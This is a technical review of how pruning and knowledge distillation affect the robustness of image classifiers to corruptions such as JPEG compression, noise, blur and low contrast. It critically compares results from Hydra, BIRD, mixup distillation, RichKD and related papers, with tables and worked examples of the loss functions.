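Another experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues probably avoids this problem. They pruned ResNet-18 to the size of MobileNetV2 and MnasNet, and it did better than the unpruned versions of both. This supports their explanation that a large network with many zero weights tends to beat a small one without them. But the small networks were trained without a teacher, so the experiment doesn't show whether pruning beats distillation.

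Networks with the same number of weights don't necessarily run at the same speed either. Scattered zeros do little to speed up a network on an ordinary processor, and *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) notes that pruning leaves a network's depth unchanged, so the pruned ResNet-50 still has 50 layers to compute, while the student has 18. When Hoffmann and colleagues removed entire filters instead, errors rose much faster than when they removed individual weights.

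The pruned ResNet-50 and the distilled ResNet-18 are closer to equal in storage. The pruned network's remaining weights take up 44 megabytes at 32 bits each, or 11 at 8 bits. Marking their positions, with one bit for each of the original 22.4 million weights, adds 2.8 megabytes. On a device short of storage, the pruned ResNet-50 looks like the better choice. Where time per photograph is the limit, the distilled ResNet-18 may still be better, but Hoffmann and colleagues did not measure running times.

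### Hydra and very high compression

At higher sparsities it matters more which weights the engineer removes. Magnitude pruning assumes that small weights are unimportant. Hydra, which Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, developed for networks that must resist attacks, learns which ones to keep. It has three phases:

1. Train the full network.
2. Freeze the weights and learn which ones to keep by scoring them, as edge-popup does.
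3. Freeze the selection and retrain the weights that remain.

Unlike edge-popup, Hydra scores the weights of a trained network, and it sets each starting score in proportion to the weight. If the largest weight in a layer is 0.5, weights of 0.4 and −0.1 start with scores of 0.8 and −0.2, multiplied by a constant for that layer. Hydra ranks scores by magnitude, so within a layer it first selects the same weights as magnitude pruning. Training can then raise the score of a small weight that turns out to matter. Random starting scores worked much worse.

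Sehwag and colleagues first tested Hydra on an adversarially trained VGG16 for CIFAR-10. Under PGD attack, the network pruned with Hydra was 1.8 points more accurate than the one pruned by magnitude at 90 per cent sparsity (49.5 against 47.7 per cent) and 7.6 points more accurate at 99 per cent (41.7 against 34.1).

Hoffmann and colleagues replaced the adversarial images with augmented ones in all three phases and applied Hydra to ResNet-18. They express compression as the original number of weights divided by the number that remain, so a ratio of 10 is 90 per cent sparsity. Up to a ratio of 10, neither Hydra nor magnitude pruning reduces corruption robustness much, and some pruned networks even improve on the unpruned one. At higher ratios, which they tested up to about 80 (nearly 99 per cent sparsity), errors rise, but more slowly with Hydra. Hydra combined with output matching gives the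 best results on all three test sets.

Magnitude pruning also works at 90 per cent sparsity here, so Hydra can't be the main reason these networks fare better than Hooker and colleagues' ResNet-50, which lost 8 to 13 points more under noise than on clean images. The augmented training images are a more likely cause, as Diffenderfer and colleagues' results with pruned CIFAR networks also suggest, and the smaller number of categories may help too.

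Hoffmann and colleagues also tested whether the selection phase needs augmented images. They always used augmented images in the first and last phases and varied only the images used for selection. The table shows how many percentage points the error changed when they chose the weights with augmented images instead of ordinary ones.

| Compression ratio | Sparsity | Clean | Corrupted | Renditions |
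|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | +0.1 | −1.1 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 90% | +1.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| 20 | 95% | −0.3 | −1.9 | −1.6 |
| 40 | 97.5% | +0.4 | −1.5 | −1.2 |

The differences are small, but error on corrupted images falls at all four ratios, while error on clean images usually rises. Some weights therefore matter more for corrupted photographs than for clean ones, and pruning based only on clean images will remove some of them.

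Hydra also beat magnitude pruning on MobileNetV2 and MnasNet. For these networks, Hoffmann and colleagues had to remove the same share of weights from each layer, because ranking weights across the whole network often removed several layers near the end entirely. Adding output matching further improved both networks on clean images and renditions, but they claim no such improvement on corrupted images. This is consistent with the results for the unpruned students, whose teacher mostly improved their recognition in general.

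### Later distillation methods and newer test images

Two later papers try to improve distillation but do not settle whether pruning is better. *Efficient and Robust Knowledge Distillation from A Stronger Teacher* (2024) replaces the usual divergence with a loss based on correlations between the teacher's and student's outputs. Its students were more accurate than ordinary distilled ones on the five of 15 CIFAR-100-C corruptions that were tested. The choice of loss also mattered in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, but much less than the choice of training images.

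*Robustness-Reinforced Knowledge Distillation with Correlation Distance and Network Pruning* (2023) combines augmentation with several teachers, some of them lightly pruned (1 to 10 per cent sparsity). Adding three pruned teachers raises the student's accuracy from 76.81 to 77.29 per cent. Adding two unpruned teachers instead raises it to 77.06, so about half of the small 0.48-point gain may come from having more teachers. These are gains in ordinary accuracy, and pruning the teachers does not make the student smaller.

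The compressed networks' gains outside the benchmark depend on how much AugMix and DeepAugment help with other images. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs for the DeepAugment paper. Training with both methods lowered ResNet-50's error on these photographs from 58.7 to 51.7 per cent, about a third of the improvement on ImageNet-C's artificial blurs, where error fell from 65 to 45 per cent. On *ImageNet-D* (2024), a test set of objects made by an image generator, networks trained with AugMix or DeepAugment did about as well as the ordinary network or worse, although both methods lower mCE on ImageNet-C.

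## Students trained on degraded images

Hoffmann and colleagues gave the teacher and the student the same version of each image. Other researchers give the teacher the clean image and the student a degraded copy, then train the student to match the teacher's output or internal features. After training, the student can classify degraded images without the teacher or the clean originals.

*Adapting Models to Signal Degradation using Distillation* (Su and Maji, 2016) describes an early version of this method. A program can make the degraded copy from the clean original, so the method needs no special photographs.

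### One JPEG-compressed photograph and its loss

Let x be the clean image, x̃ its degraded copy, p(x) the teacher's probabilities for the first and q(x̃) the student's probabilities for the second. Without the temperature, the loss is:

loss = (cross-entropy of q(x̃) with the label) + λ · KL(p(x)‖q(x̃))

It differs from ordinary distillation only in that the two networks receive different images.

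Suppose that the training program saves a photograph of a cat at JPEG quality 10 and reopens it. The compression has flattened the fur, and the student half believes that the smooth green-grey shape is a frog. With invented numbers:

| | Cat | Dog | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probabilities, clean photograph | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Student's probabilities, compressed copy | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
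| Slope of the label term | −0.50 | +0.20 | +0.30 |
| Slope of the teacher's term | −0.40 | +0.12 | +0.28 |

The cross-entropy is −ln 0.50 = 0.693 and the divergence is 0.402, so with λ = 1 the loss is 1.095. Both terms raise the cat logit and lower the other two. The label term lowers the frog logit 1.5 times as strongly as the dog logit, and the teacher's term lowers it 2.3 times as strongly. Unlike dog, frog is not a plausible mistake on the clean photograph, so the teacher's term corrects most strongly the error that compression introduced.

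A student trained on degraded images with a teacher can improve because of the images, the teacher, or both. Separating the two effects requires a control student trained without the teacher on the same degraded images, from the same starting weights and for the same number of steps. *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* (2026) includes a control of this kind, trained on degraded images alone.

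Su and Maji's results show how much the choice of control matters. They shrank photographs of birds and cars to 50 by 50 pixels, enlarged them again, and trained the same network in five ways. The figures are percentage accuracies on the blurry images.

| Training | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 39.4 | 7.6 |
| Degraded images only | 61.0 | 41.6 |
| Both kinds mixed | 62.2 | 47.3 |
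| Clean images first, then degraded | 62.3 | 48.4 |
| Degraded images with a clean-image teacher | 64.4 | 48.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from training on degraded images. On cars, the teacher seems to add 7.2 points when the student is compared with a network trained only on degraded images. But when the teacher and student have the same structure, Su and Maji can start the student from the teacher's weights, so the fairer comparison is with a network trained on clean images and then on degraded ones. By that comparison, the teacher adds 0.4 points on cars and 2.1 on birds.

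They also tried a smaller, five-layer student with a 16-layer teacher. The teacher received photographs cropped to the bird, and the student received uncropped ones. The student reached 64.6 per cent, compared with 63.7 for a student whose teacher was its own size. However, another table in the paper gives the second figure as 64.4, which would mean the larger teacher brought almost no benefit.

### Four degradations on small images

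Daultani, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Degraded image classification using knowledge distillation and robust data augmentations*, tested the method on JPEG compression, salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white pixels), Gaussian blur and Gaussian noise. They used ShakePyramidNet, with 28.5 million weights, for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ResNet-56, with 0.9 million, for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories and images of 64 by 64 pixels. Teacher and student always have the same architecture, so the student is no smaller than the teacher. Daultani, Tanaka and colleagues had concluded in an earlier paper, *ILIAC* (2023), that a larger teacher is not always necessary.

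The tests covered every JPEG quality from 100 down to 0, while CIFAR-10-C covers only 80 to 40. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The students in the last column learned by ordinary output matching.

| Dataset | Test images | Trained on clean images | Trained on JPEG images, no teacher | Trained on JPEG images, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | clean | 96.4 | 93.6 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | JPEG, all qualities | 72.8 | 89.9 | 90.2 |
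| CIFAR-100 | clean | 84.1 | 76.5 | 78.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | JPEG, quality 80–99 | 74.7 | 76.2 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | JPEG, quality 40–59 | 51.2 | 73.8 | 75.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | JPEG, quality 0–19 | 14.4 | 57.5 | 57.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | JPEG, all qualities | 48.3 | 70.9 | 72.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | clean | 57.3 | 56.5 | 59.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | JPEG, all qualities | 43.6 | 52.9 | 55.4 |

On CIFAR-100, training on compressed images raises average accuracy under JPEG compression by 22.6 points, and the teacher adds another 1.4. This training lowers accuracy on clean images by 7.6 points without a teacher and 5.3 with one. The teacher helps most on clean and lightly compressed images and doesn't help at the lowest qualities.

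The other degradations follow the same pattern. The next table shows how many points the teacher adds over the control, on clean images and averaged over all levels of each degradation.

| Degradation | CIFAR-10, clean | degraded | CIFAR-100, clean | degraded | Tiny ImageNet, clean | degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | +1.0 | +0.3 | +2.3 | +1.4 | +3.0 | +2.5 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.9 | +0.3 | +1.0 | +1.1 |
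| Gaussian blur | +1.9 | −0.3 | +6.4 | +2.7 | +9.5 | +6.2 |
| Gaussian noise | +0.7 | −0.2 | +2.1 | +1.4 | +2.7 | +2.6 |

In 11 of the 12 cases, the gain is larger on clean images than on degraded ones, so the teacher seems mainly to restore general accuracy that a network loses when it trains on degraded images. Hoffmann and colleagues' output matching had a similar effect on students that already trained on augmented images.

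These gains may not all come from distillation. Daultani and colleagues start their students from the teacher's weights, and they do not make clear whether the control also started from those weights. In Su and Maji's experiment with cars, starting from a network trained on clean images added nearly 7 points by itself. Most results also come from a single training run, so differences of 0.2 or 0.3 points mean little.

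Daultani and colleagues' own method matches features instead of outputs. It takes the activations just after the last convolutional layer, f for the teacher and g for the student, and penalizes the angle between them:

feature loss = 1 − (f · g) / (‖f‖ ‖g‖)

For f = (1, 2) and g = (2, 1), the feature loss is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. The method also randomly rotates the training images, changes their colours and erases patches. Combining the feature loss with these alterations gives 73.1 per cent accuracy on JPEG-compressed CIFAR-100 images, 0.8 points more than output matching. With ordinary augmentation, the feature loss reaches only 71.6 per cent, less than output matching, so the improvement under JPEG compression comes from the altered images. The comparison lacks a control trained with the same alterations but no teacher.

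Each of these students was trained and tested on the same single degradation, so the results can't show whether a student trained on JPEG images would also cope better with fog or brightening. Daultani and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only known degradations. Daultani and Larochelle (2024) point out in *Consolidating separate degradations model via weights fusion and distillation* that separate networks are also awkward on a small device. Four ShakePyramidNets, one for each degradation, would need 114 million weights.

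### Matching a vision transformer at three levels

*Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos, 2026) uses ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with about 86 million weights, as both teacher and student, so again there is no compression. Both start from the same pretrained weights. The teacher's weights stay frozen while the student trains on distorted copies of about 130,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet categories.

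For each of an image's 196 patches, ViT-B/16 computes a list of numbers, and it computes one more list, the class token, for the image as a whole. Several attention heads also decide how much each patch contributes to the class token. Alexis and colleagues match all three. With t and s for the teacher's and student's lists, 0 for the class token and i for a patch:

image term = ‖s₀ − t₀‖²

patch term = (1/196) · Σᵢ ‖sᵢ − tᵢ‖²

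attention term = average over heads of KL(teacher's attention map ‖ student's attention map)

loss = (image term) + (patch term) + 50 · (attention term)

They first soften the attention maps with a temperature of 2, then multiply the attention term by 50 to compensate for its small size. This stage uses no labels. They then fine-tune the student on labeled distorted images.

The distortions are missing pixels, Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur, each at two strengths. They do not include JPEG compression or brightness shifts. The distortions are severe. At the higher masking level, only about 26 of a patch's 256 pixels remain, and the student has to produce what the teacher computes from all 256. The control is the same pretrained transformer, fine-tuned on the same distorted images without a teacher. These are the accuracies at the higher strengths, in per cent.

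| Training | 90% of pixels missing | Gaussian noise | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 78.26 | 82.56 | 80.08 |
| All three terms | 81.94 | 84.64 | 83.94 |
| Without the attention term | 81.85 | 84.44 | 83.74 |
| Without the patch term | 81.39 | 83.93 | 83.82 |
| Image term only | 81.21 | 84.05 | 83.56 |

Distillation adds 2.1 to 3.9 points here and 1.3 to 2.5 at the lower strengths. The image term alone provides 72 to 90 per cent of the gain, but Alexis and colleagues did not try removing it. Removing the attention term reduces the gain by at most 0.2 points, and removing the patch term reduces it by at most 0.7. They conclude that every term contributes, but the evidence for the attention term is weak. The test set has only 5,000 images, which gives a standard error of about half a point, and the reported spreads come from redrawing the distortions, not from retraining the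 networks.

This control is better than one trained from scratch because it shares the student's starting weights, but it may not match the student's amount of training. The student trained on the distorted photographs for 25 passes before fine-tuning, and the control skipped this stage. A control trained on the labels for those 25 passes would show how much the teacher matters.

The same question applies to the largest gains, which appear when the encoders are fine-tuned on other datasets. On STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled training images, accuracy under Gaussian noise is 79.95 per cent for the control and 92.11 per cent for the distilled student. With so few labels, earlier training on 130,000 distorted photographs is a large advantage with or without a teacher.

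Alexis and colleagues also did not test the students on unseen kinds of distortion. They trained a separate encoder for each kind and tested it only on that kind. When they increased the distortion beyond the training level, the distilled students still outperformed the control, which is some evidence that the students did not merely learn one level of distortion. There is reason for caution about other kinds, because Geirhos and colleagues, whom they cite, found that training on specific corruptions does not carry over to others. They do not report accuracy on clean images, so it is unknown whether the training reduced it.

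### BIRD and held-out corruptions

Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025), in *BIRD*, reverse the arrangement by training teachers on corrupted images and showing students only clean ones. A student therefore cannot memorize what JPEG artifacts or noise look like, and any robustness it gains must come through the teacher.

In BIRD, the teacher may have learned different categories from the student. For example, the teacher trains on CIFAR-10 with 15 corruptions, including brightness and JPEG compression, while the student first learns CIFAR-100 from clean images. During distillation, both networks receive the same batch of clean CIFAR-100 images. Their outputs can't be compared because the teacher has 10 categories and the student has 100, so BIRD compares which images each network places close together and which far apart at one hidden layer.

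The measure is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let U and V hold the teacher's and student's activations, with one row per image and each column shifted to an average of zero. Then:

CKA = ‖VᵀU‖² / (‖UᵀU‖ · ‖VᵀV‖)

loss = α · (cross-entropy with the label) + (1 − α) · (1 − CKA)

Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. (The paper squares the norms in the denominator as well, probably by mistake, since identical arrangements would then not score 1.)

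Suppose each network has a single feature and the batch contains a cat, a dog and a truck. The teacher's values are 1, 1 and −2, which puts the two animals together and the truck apart. A student with values 2, 2 and −4 has the same arrangement at twice the scale, and its CKA is 12² / (6 × 24) = 1. A student with values 1, −2 and 1 groups the cat with the truck. Its CKA is (−3)² / (6 × 6) = 0.25, so the second term of the loss pushes it toward the teacher's grouping.

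Pogoncheff and Beyeler test on ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and altered colour saturation), which the teachers were not trained on. They compare BIRD with Hints, an older feature distillation method that matches the activations themselves through a learned linear mapping. The accuracies below are in per cent, and the "test average" covers clean images and all five severities of the four corruptions.

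| Student | Teacher's data → student's data | Test average, before | Hints | BIRD | Clean, before | Clean, BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 51.31 | 51.53 | 54.77 | 74.27 | 71.89 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 52.03 | 52.20 | 57.39 | 75.96 | 73.92 |
| DenseNet-169 | CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 54.51 | 54.92 | 59.04 | 78.21 | 75.48 |
| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 → Tiny ImageNet | 20.74 | 21.27 | 24.11 | 55.30 | 52.63 |
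| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-100 → Tiny ImageNet | 20.74 | 21.26 | 25.03 | 55.30 | 53.29 |

Across all nine combinations of network and data, BIRD scores 2.6 to 5.2 points higher than Hints, which adds about half a point at most. BIRD loses 2.0 to 3.9 points of accuracy on clean images. Because accuracy rises only on corrupted images, a general improvement in classification can't explain BIRD's gain, though it could explain the gains of most of Daultani and colleagues' students. Extra training is an unlikely explanation too, since the Hints students also had further training on clean images and hardly improved.

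Pogoncheff and Beyeler report that BIRD's largest gain over the strongest alternative is 16 per cent. That figure seems to be the relative rise from 20.74 for the untreated student to 24.11 for BIRD. BIRD's largest lead over the best competing method is 2.84 points, and in one case its lead is only 0.01 points.

The robustness generalizes to some degree. The teachers had not trained on any of the four test corruptions, but speckle noise resembles the three kinds of noise they had trained on, and Gaussian blur resembles defocus blur. Spatter and saturation are less like the corruptions used in training. The results do not include the students' accuracy on JPEG-compressed or brightened images, although the teachers had trained on both.

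Pogoncheff and Beyeler also trained students directly on corrupted images, without a teacher, and used their accuracy as a ceiling. On average, BIRD closes 33 per cent of the gap to that ceiling from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, 23 per cent from CIFAR-100 to Tiny ImageNet and 16 per cent from CIFAR-10 to Tiny ImageNet. So anyone who can generate corrupted images will probably get much better results by training on them. The size of the gap is uncertain, because it is unclear from the paper whether the ceiling students were trained on the four test corruptions.

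To find out what makes a good teacher, Pogoncheff and Beyeler distilled 144 teachers into ResNet-50 students on each of three datasets, for a total of 432 pairs. They varied the teachers' robustness by training them on random subsets of the corruptions. The best single predictor of a student's robustness was how well the teacher's features indicated the correct category on corrupted images. This measure explained more than half of the variation in student robustness on every dataset, which supports the view that students inherit robustness from the teacher rather than simply benefiting from having a teacher.

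BIRD's main tests of size use a small teacher and a larger student, the opposite of compression. A MobileNetV2 teacher trained on CIFAR-10 raised the test average of a ResNet-152, a network 25 times larger, from 24.41 to 28.63 per cent on Tiny ImageNet. The closest evidence for a large robust teacher and a small student is the MobileNetV2 in the table, which gained 3.4 to 4.3 points.

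## Students trained on clean or blended images

Engineers often distil from teachers that were not trained to handle noise, fog or JPEG artifacts, and train the students without corrupted images too. In the experiments below, such students usually make fewer errors on corrupted images than the same networks trained without a teacher. Much of the improvement comes from better recognition in general, but there are exceptions, especially under low contrast.

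### Mixup distillation

Mixup makes a new training image by blending two photographs, and it blends their labels in the same proportion. (AugMix blends altered copies of a single photograph.) For images x₁ and x₂ with labels y₁ and y₂, and a random number λ between 0 and 1:

x̃ = λ · x₁ + (1 − λ) · x₂

ỹ = λ · y₁ + (1 − λ) · y₂

With λ = 0.7, blending a pixel value of 0.8 from a cat photograph with one of 0.3 from a truck photograph gives 0.65, and the label becomes 70 per cent cat and 30 per cent truck. A network trained on many such blends learns to shift its prediction gradually from cat to truck as the picture changes.

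In mixup distillation, the teacher and student both receive the same blended image, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for it. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) used four teachers that had never trained on blended images. For CIFAR-100, they trained the student without labels, using only the teacher's output at a temperature of 2.

The student is a MobileNetV2 with 2.6 million weights. Trained with mixup and the best teacher, a convolutional network named ConvNeXt-Large, it reaches 86.30 per cent accuracy on clean images. It reaches 82.83 per cent with distillation but no mixup, 81.05 per cent with mixup but no teacher, and 79.52 per cent with ordinary training.

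Medina and colleagues tested six of the CIFAR-100-C corruptions, including JPEG compression but not brightness. The table shows accuracies in per cent at three of the five severities.

| Corruption | No teacher, severity 1 | 3 | 5 | ConvNeXt-Large teacher, severity 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 80.21 | 73.61 | 46.90 | 86.13 | 83.47 | 64.85 |
| Contrast | 79.72 | 67.22 | 26.87 | 86.04 | 82.88 | 65.88 |
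| Motion blur | 74.02 | 56.52 | 47.07 | 81.82 | 68.27 | 60.41 |
| JPEG compression | 63.49 | 51.53 | 42.07 | 69.48 | 55.81 | 45.57 |
| Gaussian noise | 33.78 | 10.71 | 6.06 | 47.72 | 15.38 | 9.27 |
| Pixelation | 76.38 | 61.07 | 19.45 | 81.82 | 63.64 | 18.05 |

The gain grows with severity under fog (from 5.9 to 18.0 points), low contrast (6.3 to 39.0) and motion blur (7.8 to 13.3). It shrinks under JPEG compression (from 6.0 to 3.5 points) and noise (13.9 to 3.2). The distilled student does worse than the one without a teacher at the two highest severities of pixelation.

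The gain under noise shrinks as severity rises, partly because it is measured in percentage points. The distilled student is right 1.4 to 1.5 times as often as the other student at every severity, but at severity 5 both are right so rarely that the difference is only 3 points.

### Whether blending explains the gains

Medina and colleagues argue that mixup makes the student's predictions more linear, and that this helps most with smooth corruptions, which resemble blends. To measure linearity, they compare a network's prediction for a blend with the blend of its predictions for the two original photographs:

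non-linearity = KL(λ · p(x₁) + (1 − λ) · p(x₂) ‖ p(x̃))

Suppose a teacher assigns (cat, truck) probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) to a photograph of a cat and (0.1, 0.9) to a photograph of a truck. A perfectly linear network with the same outputs for the two photographs would assign (0.5, 0.5) to an even blend of them. If the teacher assigns (0.9, 0.1) to the blend, its non-linearity is 0.51. A student that matches the teacher on both photographs but assigns (0.7, 0.3) to the blend has a non-linearity of 0.09, so its linearity gain over the teacher is 0.42.

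The next table shows how many points each student trained with a teacher gains over the student trained without one, averaged over the five severities. The last column gives the largest linearity gain that Medina and colleagues found for any λ.

| Teacher | Clean | Fog | Contrast | Motion blur | JPEG | Noise | Pixelation | Mean of six | Linearity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | 5.25 | 10.90 | 19.08 | 10.99 | 4.21 | 6.84 | 1.50 | 8.92 | 0.48 |
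| ViT-B/16 | 4.75 | 8.72 | 14.46 | 11.64 | 7.69 | 6.17 | 1.42 | 8.35 | 0.28 |
| ResNet152V2 | 3.05 | 5.82 | 9.00 | 6.28 | 6.13 | 9.27 | −0.45 | 6.01 | 0.83 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.05 | 3.05 | 10.29 | 3.70 | 0.67 | 5.51 | −4.74 | 3.08 | 0.26 |

The contrast results fit the explanation well, because lowering the contrast moves every pixel towards the picture's average, which is the same as blending the picture with plain grey. Better recognition in general can't account for the 24.4 points that ConvNeXt-Tiny's student gains at severity 5, since it is no more accurate on clean images than the student without a teacher.

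The rest of the table fits less well. Medina and colleagues write that the average gains follow the same order as the linearity gains, but ResNet152V2 has by far the largest linearity gain and ranks third on corrupted images. Clean accuracy predicts the order better. Subtracting each student's clean gain from its mean gain leaves nearly the same remainder for all four teachers (3.67, 3.60, 2.96 and 3.03 points), with the smallest for ResNet152V2.

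Pixelation is also hard to reconcile with the explanation. It replaces each small block of the picture with one colour, and Medina and colleagues suggest that this destroys the broad structure on which their students rely. But pixelation mostly removes detail and leaves the broad layout in place, so students that rely on layout should cope with it rather well. (The pixelation accuracies of the ConvNeXt-Large and ViT-B/16 students are identical at severities 2 to 5, so someone probably copied one row into the other.)

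A larger difficulty is that the paper describes the comparison student inconsistently. In most of the paper, it is described as trained with mixup but no teacher. Its clean accuracy of 81.05 per cent fits that description, as do its accuracies under mild fog and low contrast, which are above the 79.52 per cent that the ordinary student scores on clean images. In that case, it and the distilled student both trained on blends, so blending alone can't explain the difference between them. But when discussing pixelation, Medina and colleagues describe the comparison student as trained without mixup. The gains would then combine the effects of the teacher and the blending. Medina and colleagues also distilled students without mixup, but they don't report those students' accuracies on corrupted images, which would have separated the two effects.

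The choice of teacher seems to matter for JPEG-compressed photographs. ConvNeXt-Large produces the most accurate student on clean images, but that student's gain under JPEG compression is a point smaller than its clean gain. With ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, as the teacher, the JPEG gain is 2.9 points larger than the clean gain and hardly changes with compression severity.

### CLIP as a second teacher

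Mansourian, Babaei and Kasaei (2025), in *Enriching Knowledge Distillation with Cross-Modal Teacher Fusion*, keep the student's images ordinary and change the teacher. Their method, RichKD, adds CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of images and their captions. CLIP turns a picture and a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into two lists of numbers and measures how well they match. RichKD averages the scores over several phrasings per category and mixes them with the ordinary teacher's logits:

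fused logit = 0.7 · (teacher's logit) + 0.3 · (CLIP's logit)

If the teacher's logits for a photograph of a dog are 4 for dog and 5 for cat, and CLIP's are 7 and 3, the fused logits are 4.9 for dog and 4.4 for cat. The student then learns to classify the photograph as a dog instead of copying the teacher's mistake.

Mansourian and colleagues trained two ResNet-8x4 students on clean CIFAR-100 images, one by plain distillation from a ResNet-32x4 and one with CLIP's logits added. They tested both students on corrupted images and under adversarial attack; few studies run both tests. The accuracies are in per cent.

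| Test | Plain distillation | RichKD | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 73.33 | 75.32 | 1.99 |
| Gaussian noise | 14.42 | 15.02 | 0.60 |
| Motion blur | 48.45 | 49.34 | 0.89 |
| JPEG compression | 45.34 | 46.99 | 1.65 |
| Snow | 48.22 | 51.03 | 2.81 |
| Spatter | 51.16 | 55.04 | 3.88 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.001 | 23.51 | 25.75 | 2.24 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.005 | 21.91 | 23.68 | 1.77 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.010 | 19.99 | 21.70 | 1.71 |
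| PGD, weakest setting | 22.13 | 24.30 | 2.17 |
| PGD, middle setting | 15.25 | 17.72 | 2.47 |
| PGD, strongest setting | 10.61 | 12.61 | 2.00 |

RichKD scores higher than the other method in every row, under both corruption and attack. This is weak evidence that corruption robustness and adversarial robustness go together, because the student with CLIP was already two points ahead on clean images. Its average lead is similar under corruption (1.97 points) and attack (2.06 points).

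Spatter and snow are the only corruptions under which RichKD gains more than it does on clean images. Its gain under JPEG compression is slightly smaller than on clean images, even though web images like those CLIP was trained on contain many JPEG artifacts. CLIP may well recognize compressed photographs easily, but it was given only clean ones while the student was being trained, so its outputs contained little information about compression.

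The attack results are odd. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 is a quarter of one colour level. An FGSM step of that size appears to lower the plain student's accuracy by 50 points, yet a step ten times as large lowers it by only 3.5 more. Mansourian and colleagues may have measured ε on another scale, or prepared the images differently for the attack than for the clean test. Running the attack program with ε at zero would show whether the preparation differed, since the result should then match the clean accuracy of 73.33 per cent.

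Even if the figures are right, they don't support a claim of adversarial robustness. Neither student was trained to resist attacks, and the test doesn't include AutoAttack. Xiao and colleagues' full-precision ResNet-18 lost nearly all its accuracy in their worst-case test, which does include AutoAttack, and a similar drop here would nearly erase a two-point lead.

### How a student inherits insensitivity to colour

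A student can learn to tolerate image changes that are absent from its own training data if its teacher already tolerates them. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with randomly altered brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. They then distilled it into ResNet-18 students using only photographs with their original colours. To test the networks, they altered the colours of all 50,000 validation images and counted how often each network predicted the same class before and after.

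The teacher's answers agreed in 92.5 per cent of cases, and those of a ResNet-18 trained alone agreed in 71.3 per cent. A student trained to match the teacher's outputs reached 82.1 per cent, about halfway between them, and one trained with the contrastive loss reached 79.5 per cent. The students' agreement was much lower when Ojha and colleagues used a teacher that had not trained on altered colours, so the insensitivity comes from this particular teacher rather than from distillation in general.

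A student can learn this without ever seeing the same photograph in two colourings, and Ojha and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain how. Suppose two numbers describe each photograph, one for shape and one for brightness, and a positive score means "cat". The teacher's score depends only on shape.

| Photograph | Shape | Brightness | Label | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | cat | 2 |
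| B | 1 | 2 | cat | 1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | not a cat | −1 |

A student that learns from the labels could use brightness as its score and get all three right. It would then fail as soon as someone darkened photograph A. A student that has to reproduce the teacher's scores must find two weights and a constant that satisfy three equations:

2a + b + c = 2

a + 2b + c = 1

−a − b + c = −1

The only solution is a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0, which is the teacher. The student's output now doesn't depend on brightness, although nothing in the training data showed directly that brightness is irrelevant. If each photograph is described by m numbers, m + 1 sufficiently varied photographs are enough to recover the teacher.

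Deep networks are nonlinear, and their students copy the teacher only in part. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher on three versions of a set of handwritten digits, including one with coloured backgrounds, and distilled it using only the grey originals. They then compared the networks' decision boundaries on coloured digits. Similarity to the teacher was 0.67 for a student trained to match the teacher's outputs and 0.42 for a network trained without a teacher.

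The transfer also depends on which layers are matched and which architectures are used. Matching a middle layer transferred little colour insensitivity, while matching deeper layers transferred more. A ResNet-18 student acquired less of it from a vision transformer than from a ResNet-50.

The effect probably extends to brightness, which was one of the four properties that Ojha and colleagues altered. But they always changed it together with other properties, so its share of the result is unknown. They also measured agreement rather than accuracy, so a network that mistakes a dog for a cat in both versions of a picture counts as consistent. Testing the same students on ImageNet-C's brightness images would isolate the effect of brightness and measure accuracy.

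Students also inherit weaknesses. Ojha and colleagues altered images until the ResNet-50 teacher misclassified them, then tested the students on those images. A ResNet-18 trained alone misclassified 44.2 per cent of them, while ResNet-18 students distilled from that teacher misclassified 48 to 52 per cent. In a separate test with VGG networks, the images were altered to fool an unrelated network, and distilled and independent students misclassified them about equally often. An attacker who knows which public network served as the teacher therefore has a small advantage.

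### Other changes in the test images

*ShiftKD* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 distillation methods, using a ResNet-50 teacher and a ResNet-18 student, on five datasets whose test images differ from the training images in ways other than corruption. In three of the datasets the style changes, for example from paintings and cartoons to photographs. In the other two, a misleading link between colour and category weakens or reverses. None of the datasets tests JPEG compression or brightness.

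| Dataset | No teacher | Plain distillation | With mixup | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (style) | 75.99 | 81.12 | 80.07 | 82.59 |
| OfficeHome (style) | 63.47 | 65.44 | 65.74 | 70.74 |
| DomainNet (style) | 34.42 | 37.50 | 39.39 | 38.80 |
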